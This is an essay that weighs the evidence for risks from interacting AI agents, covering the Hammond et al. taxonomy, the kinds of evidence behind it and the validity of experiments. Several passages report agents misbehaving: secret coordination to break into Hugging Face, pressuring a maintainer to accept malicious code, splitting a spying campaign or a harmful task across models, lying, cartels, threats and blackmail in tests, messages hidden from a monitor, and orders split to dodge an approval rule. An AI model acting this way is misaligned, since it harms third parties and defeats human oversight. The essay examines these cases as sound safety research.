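# How good is the evidence for the risks of interacting AI agents?

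## The risk categories and the kinds of evidence behind them

An AI agent is a system that plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and reacts to the results over many steps with little human direction. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment and affect one another through their actions. The agents may all work for one owner, as when a software company splits a project among copies of the same model, or for owners who don't know each other, as when one person's shopping assistant negotiates with a shop's sales assistant. Multi-agent risks are the dangers that arise from these interactions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of tests for agent safety, includes among them hazards that are absent when each agent works alone.

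Developers still test agents mostly one at a time, but good results for each agent don't necessarily mean the group is safe. Gradient Institute warns in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

The inference can fail in several ways. Agents can serve their users faithfully and still come into conflict because the users want incompatible things. Agents can also have correlated failures, where many make the same mistake at once because they share a model, a context or an environment. Suppose a company has three agents check every payment, and each misses one fraud in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fraud one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the three are copies of one model reading the same documents, they may well miss the same frauds,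 which would raise the figure towards one in ten.

Some failures in a group of agents would happen without the group. Ten agents in a chain, each right 95% of the time, get the whole job right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), but one agent taking ten steps at the same accuracy does no better. The interaction effect is the part of an outcome that would vanish if the same agents worked without contact, and on a strict reading only that part counts as a multi-agent risk.

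### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025) set out the classification that later writers tend to borrow. It sorts the dangers into three failure modes, which are ways a group of agents can go wrong, and seven risk factors, which are conditions that can produce those failures. It leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. The report has 44 authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes, but they state that authorship does not mean endorsing every claim in it, so the number of authors is not much evidence in itself that the claims are right.

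In the talk *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, given while the report was still in preparation, Hammond derives the failure modes from two questions: whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate, and whether the agents have the same goals.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. For example, two coding agents on one project might each repair the same file, with the second overwriting the first one's repair. Agents have the same goal in this sense only if they want the same outcome, as two rowers in one boat nearly do. Two runners who both want the gold medal don't share a goal, because each wants to be the one who wins it.

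Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly than people do in everyday speech, applying it to any outcome in such a setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. This covers wars, but also their example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Once everybody's assistant does this, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty.

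Collusion is cooperation where people do not want it, typically at a third party's expense, as when the pricing agents of two rival shops both keep prices high and customers pay more. Agents need not be rivals to collude. Under this definition, an agent also colludes if it is supposed to check another agent's work but approves everything because the two have compatible aims. A fourth combination, in which people want cooperation among agents with completely opposed goals, is ruled out by definition, because one agent can gain only what another loses.

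The risk factors cut across the failure modes. In plain terms they are:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that matter to a joint decision and others do not. A buyer who cannot check the condition of a used car walks away from a good one.
- Network effects: the pattern of connections among agents lets a small change in one place alter the behaviour of the whole. One agent misreads a document, ten others repeat its summary, and the mistake now looks like agreement.
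- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices favour some behaviours over others, including bad ones. If customers keep whichever negotiating agents win the most, the bullies survive.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another can set off loops that nobody planned. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon, each reacting to the other, ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
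- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss good bargains, while agents that can bind themselves can also make believable threats. A ransomware gang earns more if its victims feel sure that payment will bring their files back.
- Emergent agency: a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. A single termite may be unable to build a mound, but a colony builds one.
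- Multi-agent security: some attacks and weak points exist only because many agents interact. An attacker cuts a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces and hands each piece to a different agent.

Hammond and colleagues stress that these factors are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. A single failure can involve several of them. For example, private information might start a conflict, mutual adaptation might escalate it, and the parties might be unable to agree a truce because neither can commit to keeping one. This overlap makes the scheme useful for explaining a failure after the fact, but it also makes it harder to judge how much evidence supports any one category, since the same case can count as evidence for three.

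### What the 13 case studies cover

Hammond and colleagues write that, wherever possible, they ground the risks in real events, earlier research or new experiments, "not merely hypothetical speculation". They ran their own experiments only where they could find neither a suitable historical example nor an existing result. Of their 13 case studies, seven come from earlier research, three are historical and three are new experiments. A table gives the origin of each case and marks the risk categories it illustrates. All but one of the cases illustrate more than one category, so the table has 29 marks in total.

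| Category | Cases marked | Historical | Earlier research | New experiment | Cases in the category's own chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Collusion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Information asymmetries | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Network effects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Selection pressures | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Destabilising dynamics | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
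| Commitment and trust | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Emergent agency | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent security | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

There are five cases of conflict. The only case of miscoordination is an experiment in which models trained on American and Indian driving rules get in an ambulance's way. There are no historical cases of miscoordination, information asymmetries or multi-agent security problems.

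Five of the 13 cases are listed with risk factors but no failure mode. This makes some sense, because Hammond and colleagues discuss failures caused by agents' incompetence or vulnerability, rather than by their aims, under the risk factors. But they also introduce the risk factors as the mechanisms by which the failure modes arise, and for those five cases the table doesn't link the risk factors to any failure mode.

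Emergent agency has the fewest marks in the table. One is for the German petrol stations in the chapter on collusion, and the other is for the splitting of a harmful task between two models in the chapter on security. Hammond and colleagues say in a footnote that this is their only category without its own case study, and that they know of no example of collective agency that involves advanced AI agents or poses an obvious risk. The mark for the split task is also doubtful. The chapter's definition describes emergent behaviours as "distinct from mere accumulations (as in Case Study 12, for example)", and Case Study 12 is the split task. The parenthesis could be giving an example of emergent behaviour or of mere accumulation. If it refers to accumulation, as its position suggests, the table lists as emergent agency a case that the definition excludes.

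A failure mode can have a short row in the table even if many papers have studied it. *Survey of Multi-agent LLM Evaluations*, a student's class project, sorted 32 papers that test groups of language-model agents by the same three failure modes. Twenty-six dealt with miscoordination, which has the fewest cases in the table, while roughly half dealt with conflict and five with collusion. These numbers are rough because one person did the sorting, often from abstracts alone. Most of the 32 papers do not try to measure any recognised danger, so there can be many tests of teamwork but little evidence of harmful miscoordination.

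The table contains no event in which advanced agents did unplanned damage. Its historical cases concern fuel-pricing software, stock-trading algorithms and automated weapons systems. This is partly because the classification dates from February 2025. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's post announcing it that month, said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), by a strategist at the same foundation, discussed three prominent incidents with frontier agents, meaning agents built on the most capable models of their time.

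### Five kinds of support

How far to trust a case depends on what was observed and which claim the observation can support. The labels "historical", "earlier research" and "new experiment" show where a case came from but are a weak guide to its reliability. The weakest claim is that a failure is possible in some setting. A stronger claim is about mechanism, that the named cause produces the failure. Next comes propensity, which is what agents tend to do unprompted, as distinct from what they are able to do. The strongest claims are about frequency, which is how often the failure occurs in real use, and harm, which is how much damage it does when it occurs. Evidence can support a stronger claim without settling the weaker ones. For example, investigators can know the losses from a market crash to the dollar while they still argue about its cause.

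Argument means reasoning from incentives or mathematics without observing agents. It can prove that a risk is possible. Suppose two agents have made an agreement on behalf of their users. If both keep it, each user gains 3. If both break it, each gains 1. If only one breaks it, that agent's user gains 5 and the other user gets nothing. Each agent does better for its user by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two agents that care only about their own users will both break it, and each user will gain 1 instead of 3. This is conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it, and no experiment is needed to prove that it can happen. Real agents may not act this way, though. Hammond and colleagues also describe a contrary line of reasoning, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality: an agent facing a near-copy of itself should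 keep the agreement, because the copy will probably make the same choice. We can't tell from argument alone which way current models reason.

A toy game is a small formal game with fixed moves and payoffs. The agreement above becomes one when researchers have two real models play it. They can repeat the game thousands of times and change one feature at a time, for instance by hiding the other side's past moves or swapping one model for another. This makes toy games very good at isolating a mechanism. They also give a rate of broken agreements per round, but that rate doesn't estimate how often agents break agreements outside the game. The game may also have been in the models' training data. Hammond and colleagues mention this problem, the contamination of training data with test material, among those that tests of groups inherit from tests of single systems.

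In a simulated environment, such as a shared codebase or a mock market, agents act freely and can do things that no designer listed in advance. This makes simulations well suited to studying propensity and failures that take time to develop. The *Survey of Multi-agent LLM Evaluations* gives the example of a simulated vending-machine business, where irrecoverable failures rarely happen in a single step but become much more frequent over thousands of steps. A simulation has to resemble the world closely enough to predict it but stay simple enough to analyse. Hammond and colleagues note that large populations of the most advanced agents would cost too much to run, so researchers may have to use smaller models as stand-ins. The wording of the task matters too, because if the instructions hint at the bad behaviour, the study measures obedience rather than propensity.

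A historical episode is a past event involving simpler algorithms that serves as an analogy for advanced agents. The stakes were real, and sometimes the damage was measured, as with the 2010 Flash Crash. But the analogy may not hold, because software that follows a fixed trading rule cannot read a rival's message and reconsider, as an advanced agent can. That difference could make outcomes better or worse. An episode on its own also can't show how often such failures happen, because people write up the disasters and not the many uneventful days.

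An incident is an unplanned harmful or unauthorised event involving real AI agents. A single well-documented incident shows that such an event is possible. It is weaker evidence of mechanism, because there is no comparison run of the same agents without contact, and of propensity, because the conditions may have been unusual. In one of the incidents that Anderson discusses, OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems for the tests and was using models with reduced refusals. Incidents are also poor evidence of frequency, because the denominator is again missing and companies often decide for themselves what to disclose.

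There is therefore almost no evidence at the upper part of the ladder. To estimate how often failures happen, researchers need to count both the failures and the interactions in which they could have happened, using agents in ordinary use. None of the 13 case studies provides these counts for frontier agents. Hammond and colleagues call for new methods to find out how likely and how severe these risks are, and for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

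### Three kinds of validity

Even a study that addresses the right claim can fail to provide good evidence for it, and methodologists distinguish three ways this can happen. One example can illustrate all three. Researchers have tested language-model agents on Avalon, a party game in which players belong to secret teams. Suppose that the agents on a secret team win more often when they can send each other private messages.

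Internal validity concerns whether the messages caused the extra wins. A researcher would check this by running the same agents with the channel closed and everything else unchanged. External validity concerns whether the result holds in other settings, such as among purchasing agents that bid for a city contract, where the messages go through a company's own systems and an auditor may read them later.

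Construct validity is whether a test or category captures the thing it is named after. Reporting the extra wins as "collusion" weakens construct validity because deceiving other players is part of Avalon. The *Survey of Multi-agent LLM Evaluations* distinguishes whether an agent could collude from whether it would. A high score in such a game is some evidence that an agent could collude against people, but much weaker evidence that it would. All five of the collusion papers in that survey used party games. Even a perfectly controlled experiment of this kind, repeated in a dozen different games, would not measure the propensity to collude.

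The same question applies to the categories. When Hammond gave the talk, the list of risk factors had eight entries, including problems with training data and "emergent behavior". The published report folds the training data problems into other factors and changes "emergent behavior" to "emergent agency". Both changes are reasonable, but the marks in the table depend on how the categories are defined. The table counts the German petrol stations under collusion, selection pressure and emergent agency. A reader can accept that pricing software raised fuel prices and still doubt that two such programs amount to a new agent with a goal of its own.

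## The case for accepting the categories now

Researchers who would accept the categories now want to use them to decide what developers should test for, record and prevent, before anyone knows how often each failure happens. They don't claim to have good evidence for every category. To some extent, this use has already begun. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists miscoordination, conflict and undesirable collusion among the risks that developers should design agents to avoid. By its account, older research fields have made progress on these problems, but their techniques have not yet reached frontier AI.

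Supporters' two main reasons are that some of the predicted failures have since happened and that agents may be in use everywhere before good data on the rest exist.

### Predictions and what followed them

Anderson bases the first argument on three incidents. OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated to break into another AI company, Hugging Face. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used another Anthropic model, Claude, to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and assign them to other copies of Claude. "None of this was unanticipated," Anderson writes, because Hammond and colleagues had described such threats, and so had Schroeder de Witt in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

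A prediction that came true is good evidence only if its author made it before the event, if it was specific enough to fail, and if the same prediction would not have followed from a rival account. The rival account here is that the incidents involved no interaction effect. For a reader who starts out finding the two accounts equally likely, an incident with a 60% chance of happening under the multi-agent account and a 50% chance under the rival should raise confidence in the multi-agent account only to about 55%. If the chance under the rival were 5%, confidence should rise to about 92%.

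The spying campaign was disclosed after a specific warning about this kind of attack. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that someone could carry out a cyberattack by splitting it into steps and giving them to different models. They drew on a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Each model alone produced insecure code in less than 3% of attempts, while the pair did so in 43%. Nine months after the warning, Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, a real attack that used a mechanism first shown in a laboratory.

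The match isn't perfect, since the pair in the experiment gained from having different strengths and GTG-1002 used copies of one model. The bigger problem is that a person with a single chatbot can also spread a forbidden job over several conversations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments, lists breaking requests into smaller steps among the ways users still get round safeguards. So someone who had never thought about interacting agents could have predicted much the same attack.

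Schroeder de Witt's original text of May 2025 anticipated the Hugging Face break-in in general terms but not in detail. It compares swarm attacks to the floods of traffic that attackers use to knock websites offline, and a separate entry describes harmful behaviour that arises spontaneously in a group, with no outside attacker. The passage closest to what OpenAI's agents did describes swarms that do damage because somebody specified their objectives badly, but it appears only in a later version that cites papers from 2026. The rival account also explains part of the incident. Anderson concedes that the agents probably would not have found one another's hidden messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The best evidence that contact made things worse is that some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

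The warning about social engineering fits less closely. Hammond and colleagues meant coordinated agents that manipulate large numbers of people with personalised messages. Mythos 5 pressured one maintainer, although its copies used accounts that other agents had created.

Hammond and colleagues list more than 30 specific problems under their ten categories, and the original table in *Open Challenges* has 11 threats. Anyone who makes that many predictions will probably get some right. The two sets of warnings also aren't independent. Schroeder de Witt co-wrote the Hammond report and reuses several of its case studies, and Anderson works for the foundation that published it. This doesn't make the warnings wrong, but their agreement adds little evidence that they are right.

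All three incidents concern security or unwanted cooperation, so they provide some support for those parts of the classification and almost none for the parts about miscoordination, unstable markets or agents that cannot make believable promises.

Critics can object more generally that broad categories are easy to "confirm". Suppose two scheduling agents agree on a four o'clock meeting when three o'clock would have suited one user better and the other just as well. This counts as conflict in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, so the prediction that agents will come into conflict is almost certain to come true, and we would learn very little from that about wars or ruined businesses. A failure that fitted no category wouldn't count against the scheme either, because Hammond and colleagues don't claim that their list of risk factors is complete.

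Supporters can answer that the scheme describes possible failures without predicting how common they are, so it can include rare ones, as a medical textbook includes rare diseases. On this view, the scheme succeeds if it leads testers to failures they would otherwise miss, and they still miss a lot. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no security tests of leading models that covered more than one system at a time. Eighteen months later, Anderson could find only two exceptions in system cards, the documents in which developers report their safety tests: a set of basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

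I think this answer works, but it gives up part of the original claim. If the categories are only a guide to where to look, the three incidents show that the guide is useful in some places, but not that each category describes a serious danger.

### Acting before the data arrive

The second argument doesn't depend on any of the predictions having come true. It rests on what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited. Bengio and colleagues apply it to AI in general and make no policy recommendations, so supporters have to make the case for accepting these particular categories themselves.

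A developer can test a single model before release, but these risks depend on how a large and varied population of agents behaves, and that population doesn't exist until many people have deployed their agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments on groups of Claude agents, concludes that people will find out what makes interactions among agents go well either "deliberately and early" or, by default, "in production", once such interactions far outnumber those among humans. Anthropic adds that nothing in its results suggests the failures will fix themselves.

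In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the existing evidence is biased, so policymakers who rely on it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and effects on society are hard to measure in a laboratory. Both biases are probably stronger for groups of agents, because a single agent is easier to test and the records of an interaction may be split between two companies.

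A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues count that record among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one-in-five chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine flights in a row about 13% of the time (0.8 to the ninth power). A few months without incident among interacting agents would be similarly weak evidence that a rare failure can't happen.

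Their historical argument is less convincing. Casper and colleagues point out that industries called for more research to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. But in all of these cases the warnings turned out to be right. A fair test would also include false alarms, and would consider whether anyone could have told the two groups apart at the time.

Casper and colleagues propose a fairly modest government response to thin evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is process. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because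 these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports of serious incidents.

None of the 15 depends on a particular theory of risk, so a government could adopt them all without having heard of miscoordination or emergent agency. This weakens the paper as an argument for the categories. The categories might still help with the details. For example, a standard incident form might have fields for which model was involved and what it did, but not for which other agents it had been in contact with, unless the form's designers already suspected that contact matters.

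Stronger measures need more evidence, because they can backfire. Anderson gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic trained to resist hostile agents. In Vending Bench Arena, the model began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals. Anthropic blamed this training together with some training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Training meant to protect agents from one multi-agent risk had apparently helped to cause two others.

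Some supporters may argue from expected harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks, including multi-agent risks. On average, the experts gave each risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even if the experts were ten times too pessimistic about multi-agent risks, a 0.5% chance of losing $100 billion would be an expected loss of $500 million, enough to fund many experiments.

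But the same calculation applies to all 24 risks, and to any other risk that somebody says has a small probability and a large loss. The main objection to acting on argument alone is that an argument no observation could disprove can justify anything. Its supporters can say that the danger has not arrived yet if nothing goes wrong, and that the warning was right if something does. The survey figures are also hard to take literally. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 71%. The risks overlap, which would lower that number, but it seems safer to read the answers as a measure of concern. Saeri and colleagues describe them as expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

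The choice between learning early and learning in production has a similar weakness, because learning in production is often fine. People learn to run most software safely by releasing it, watching it fail in small ways and repairing it. This becomes dangerous when the first failures are large or irreversible, as they might be if thousands of agents made the same mistake at once. Anthropic has some evidence of such uniformity, including a trial in which 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name. But it expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. Researchers could measure how much more they vary, which would help show how urgent it is to learn early.

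Supporters could answer the objection more generally by stating in advance what would count against them. Hammond and colleagues come close when they write that miscoordination should ease as models improve, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. But no result could contradict the second claim, because they say only that these problems "may" get worse. If they had predicted that conflict would get worse, Anthropic would already have some evidence against them. When it gave agents incompatible instructions, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled. That result is mixed, though, because the more capable models often locked the others out before making peace.

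Many of the people in this debate hold parts of both views. Hammond and colleagues call discussion of emergent agency among advanced agents "necessarily quite speculative", but they include it as a category. On the other side, Bommasani and colleagues ask for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, in an article that Casper and colleagues quote. They also call for incident reporting and monitoring, which are on Casper's list too. Casper and colleagues quote Sayash Kapoor as a sceptic about estimating the risk from very advanced AI, but Kapoor, Casper and Bommasani were all in the writing group of the report that describes the evidence dilemma.

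## The case that the evidence is too weak

People can find this evidence too weak without thinking that interacting agents are safe. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute call for better experiments because they consider the risk serious. They write about scheming by single models, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, but their criticism also applies to groups of agents. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without noticing.

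A sceptic about multi-agent risks can make two objections. One is that researchers test agents in artificial settings, which reveal little about agents in ordinary use. The other is that even when a result is sound, interaction may not have caused the misbehaviour, because each agent would have misbehaved alone.

### Six reasons to distrust artificial settings

The most obvious problem is that agents may produce a result because their prompt instructs them to. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), updated in September 2026, reports an audit of 576 simulations in which language models play groups of people. Six models read the prompts and flagged 50.6% of them as steering the agents. This figure is rough because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to flag harmless personality descriptions. But the researchers also reran a fake-news simulation in which the agents were instructed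 to show confirmation bias. When they deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

Steering can be less obvious than this. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee after learning of an affair. The scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. They also suspect that a menacing story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told both to finish its task and to shut down may waver between the two. It might waver in the same way, without seeming like a threat to humanity, if it were told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better.

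Another doubt is whether the models' behaviour comes from their interaction or from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend an experiment in which language models met in random pairs and each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Whole populations came to agree on one letter, although nobody coordinated them. In the original critique, *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat it. The populations could therefore have agreed because the models remembered published research, and the outcome alone can't show whether they did.

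Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that knowing the game doesn't tell a model which letter the population will settle on. Populations favoured some letters even when each agent had shown no preference on its own, and small groups of agents committed to another letter could overturn an established choice. Knowing the game doesn't explain the second result well, since the textbook advice is to stick with the established letter.

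The prisoner's dilemma, a game about keeping or breaking an agreement, is more exposed to this problem because textbooks give the answer along with the game. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless argues that models reason in such games. In tournaments, their play depended on the opponent and on how long the game was likely to last, and some opponents moved partly at random, which a memorised script could not anticipate. The paper also relies on the models' written reasons, which are weaker evidence because, as Gradient Institute warns, an agent's explanation may not reflect the computation that produced its move.

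How much training-data contamination matters depends on what the experiment is for. It undermines a study of how conventions arise from nothing, but not necessarily a forecast of how agents will behave. A deployed pricing agent will have the same economics textbooks in its training data, and if it fixes prices because it remembers how cartels work, customers pay just as much as if it had worked out the strategy itself. Contamination makes the forecast unreliable only if the real situation resembles the textbook less than the experimental game did.

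Models may also recognise that they are in an experiment. In the PIMMUR audit, six recent models correctly identified what the simulation was about from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% of cases for strategic games. The problem seems to be growing, since older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a pilot study of 39 papers.

Models can behave differently when they recognise an experiment. In one simulation of friends and enemies, models cited the theory under test in their reasoning. When the researchers disguised the theory, the share of groups that fitted it fell from 61% to 34%. But the disguise required removing the labels showing which agents were friends, so part of the fall may reflect a harder task. Summerfield and colleagues add that recognising a test from its transcript is different from knowing that one is being tested, just as a program can sort indoor photographs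 from outdoor ones without detecting whether its own computer is indoors. The direction of any bias is also unclear, since a model might behave well because it expects a safety test or badly because the scenario reads like a thriller.

Another worry is that simulated populations made from a single model may vary less than human ones. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models tend to act as an "average persona" because training rewards common expressions over rare ones. When asked to guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people did (33, 50 and 66) but chose the numbers in between much less often. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared their results with human data. Only nine of those 14 checked whether the agents varied as much as people do, and most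 of the nine found that they varied less.

Simulating a population with copies of one model is a serious flaw in a forecast about people, but it may be realistic in a forecast about agents. If one company's model runs most of the agents in a market, a population of copies is the right one to study, and Gradient Institute lists the shared weaknesses of such populations as a failure mode in its own right. The experiment is misleading only if the real agents will be more varied than the simulated ones.

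Artificial worlds also leave out most of what surrounds a real transaction. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 110 papers that test groups of language models and found that most used simple environments described in text. In a wider literature of more than 1,400 papers, it found only 22 that modelled or discussed agents acting at their own pace instead of in a fixed order. Gradient Institute says that experiments also tend to be short, offer few tools and give agents tidy information. Artificial worlds usually have no contracts, courts or auditors, and the penalty for breaking a promise is a few points instead of the possible loss of a customer.

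But institutions can cause trouble as well as prevent it. In an example that Gradient Institute invented, one agent keeps a shop's shelves full and another protects its cash. The second starts requiring the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into batches of $9,999. A simulation without the approval rule would miss both the safeguard and the first agent's way around it. So the absence of institutions is a reason to distrust the results, but not to think they exaggerate the danger.

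Finally, results change with the wording of the prompt. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which changing the story around a game dramatically changed a model's strategy, even though the payoffs stayed the same. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) reports that the role a prompt assigns also affects results. This sensitivity may help explain why findings conflict. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with partners who broke the agreement in up to 30% of rounds, and another in which models stopped cooperating for good after a betrayal. Results also differ between models, with Llama 3 behaving much more exploitatively than Llama 2.

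Gradient Institute concludes that changing the wording of a prompt, or adding a tool, in effect means testing a different agent. Some results are less sensitive to wording than this suggests. In the fake-news simulation, removing the instruction to show confirmation bias still made a clear difference after the researchers rephrased the prompts.

### What a weak result can still establish

Defenders of the experiments have a good reply to the claim that a failure is impossible. If a developer says its agents could never collude without being told to, one clean counterexample in a toy game refutes that, however artificial the game. Researchers sometimes call this an existence proof. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of deceptive stock trading that used the term and made no claim about how likely the behaviour was in practice.

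Later readers often drop the caveat. For example, a well-known story about GPT-4 leaves out a researcher's help. In the story, the model hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretends to be blind so that the worker will solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model had no access to the web. An existence proof also refutes only people who say that these failures can't happen, and few careful sceptics make that claim.

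Experiments with steered prompts can still show what agents are capable of. When researchers order two agents to hide messages from a monitor, they learn whether the agents can do it, though not whether they would do it unprompted. For some risks this is enough, because a criminal would write the steering prompt anyway. A careless owner might do the same. A shopkeeper could easily tell a pricing agent to put profit above everything else, and a laboratory prompt with that instruction would then be a fair sample of real use, even if it had seemed to rig the experiment.

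Defenders also say that some simulations have predicted how people behave. Wu and colleagues discuss a study in which GPT-3, given the profiles of thousands of survey respondents, reproduced the links between their backgrounds, attitudes and votes. But much of this success consists of reproducing results that were already known. Those results, or discussions of them, may have been in the model's training data, and Wu and colleagues think that many claims of prediction overstate what the models can do. Correct forecasts of data that nobody had yet collected would be much better evidence. Even those would only show that language models imitate people well, while the multi-agent risks depend on what the agents themselves will do.

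By its own account, *The PIMMUR Principles* does not apply to studies that examine only how a group of machines behaves and make no claim about people. It also excludes tests of practical work such as coding, which are among the closest to deployment. A sceptic therefore can't use it to say that half of all experiments on agent risk use steering prompts. But the worry about steering prompts still applies to any study that claims to measure propensity.

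The six threats don't reach all the evidence equally. The table gives a rough judgement of how much of each kind they affect.

| Threat | Toy games | Simulated environments | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompts | Some | Some | Few |
| Games in training data | Most | Some | Hardly any |
| Recognising a test | Most | Some | Those that began in a test |
| Copies of one model | Only if real agents will vary more | Only if real agents will vary more | None, since the copies were real |
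| Missing institutions | All | Most | Those confined to a test |
| Dependence on wording and model | All | All | All |

Only the last threat weakens all the evidence from language-model agents. It applies even to real incidents, because those also involved particular models with particular instructions, and the next version may act differently. None of the six threats applies to historical episodes or arguments from incentives, but only because neither involves observing language-model agents.

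Sceptics and supporters may disagree less than they seem to. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) accept simulations of people as a way to explore hypotheses if the pattern persists across reruns, rewording and a change of model, but they reject precise numerical forecasts from unconstrained models. If the same standard applies to experiments on agents, those experiments can support using the categories as a list of things to look for, as many supporters now do, but they can't support any estimate of how often the failures will happen.

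### Would each agent have misbehaved alone?

An experiment could avoid all six problems and still fail to support a separate category for multi-agent risks. Suppose ten agents share a codebase and one of them deletes another agent's work to finish faster. If the same model, working alone, would have deleted a human's work for the same reason, the fault lies in the model and developers should fix it there. Calling the risk "multi-agent" adds nothing. Groups of agents may still do harm, but on this view the harm doesn't need its own category.

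La Malfa and colleagues come close to this position, although they criticise the field's vocabulary rather than its warnings about safety. They point out that developers mostly train language models to answer users, not to interact with one another. In many so-called multi-agent systems, a script or a central coordinator directs the agents, and some systems just take a majority vote among copies of a model. They also looked at more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour. Only a few defined a way to measure it. Most described the most striking episodes, so it is unclear whether the group produced the behaviour or a capable model would have done the same in any setting.

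Summerfield and colleagues find the same problem, missing controls, in research on scheming. They object to studies that compare a model with perfect behaviour, because any system that makes random errors will fall short of it. In a study of groups, the natural comparison is the same agent acting alone. Gradient Institute recommends such comparisons.

If the objection is right, an agent should misbehave about as often alone as it does with live partners, given the same goal, tools, information and time. Recorded messages should affect it as much as messages from partners that can react. Training that stops an agent misbehaving alone should also stop the group misbehaving.

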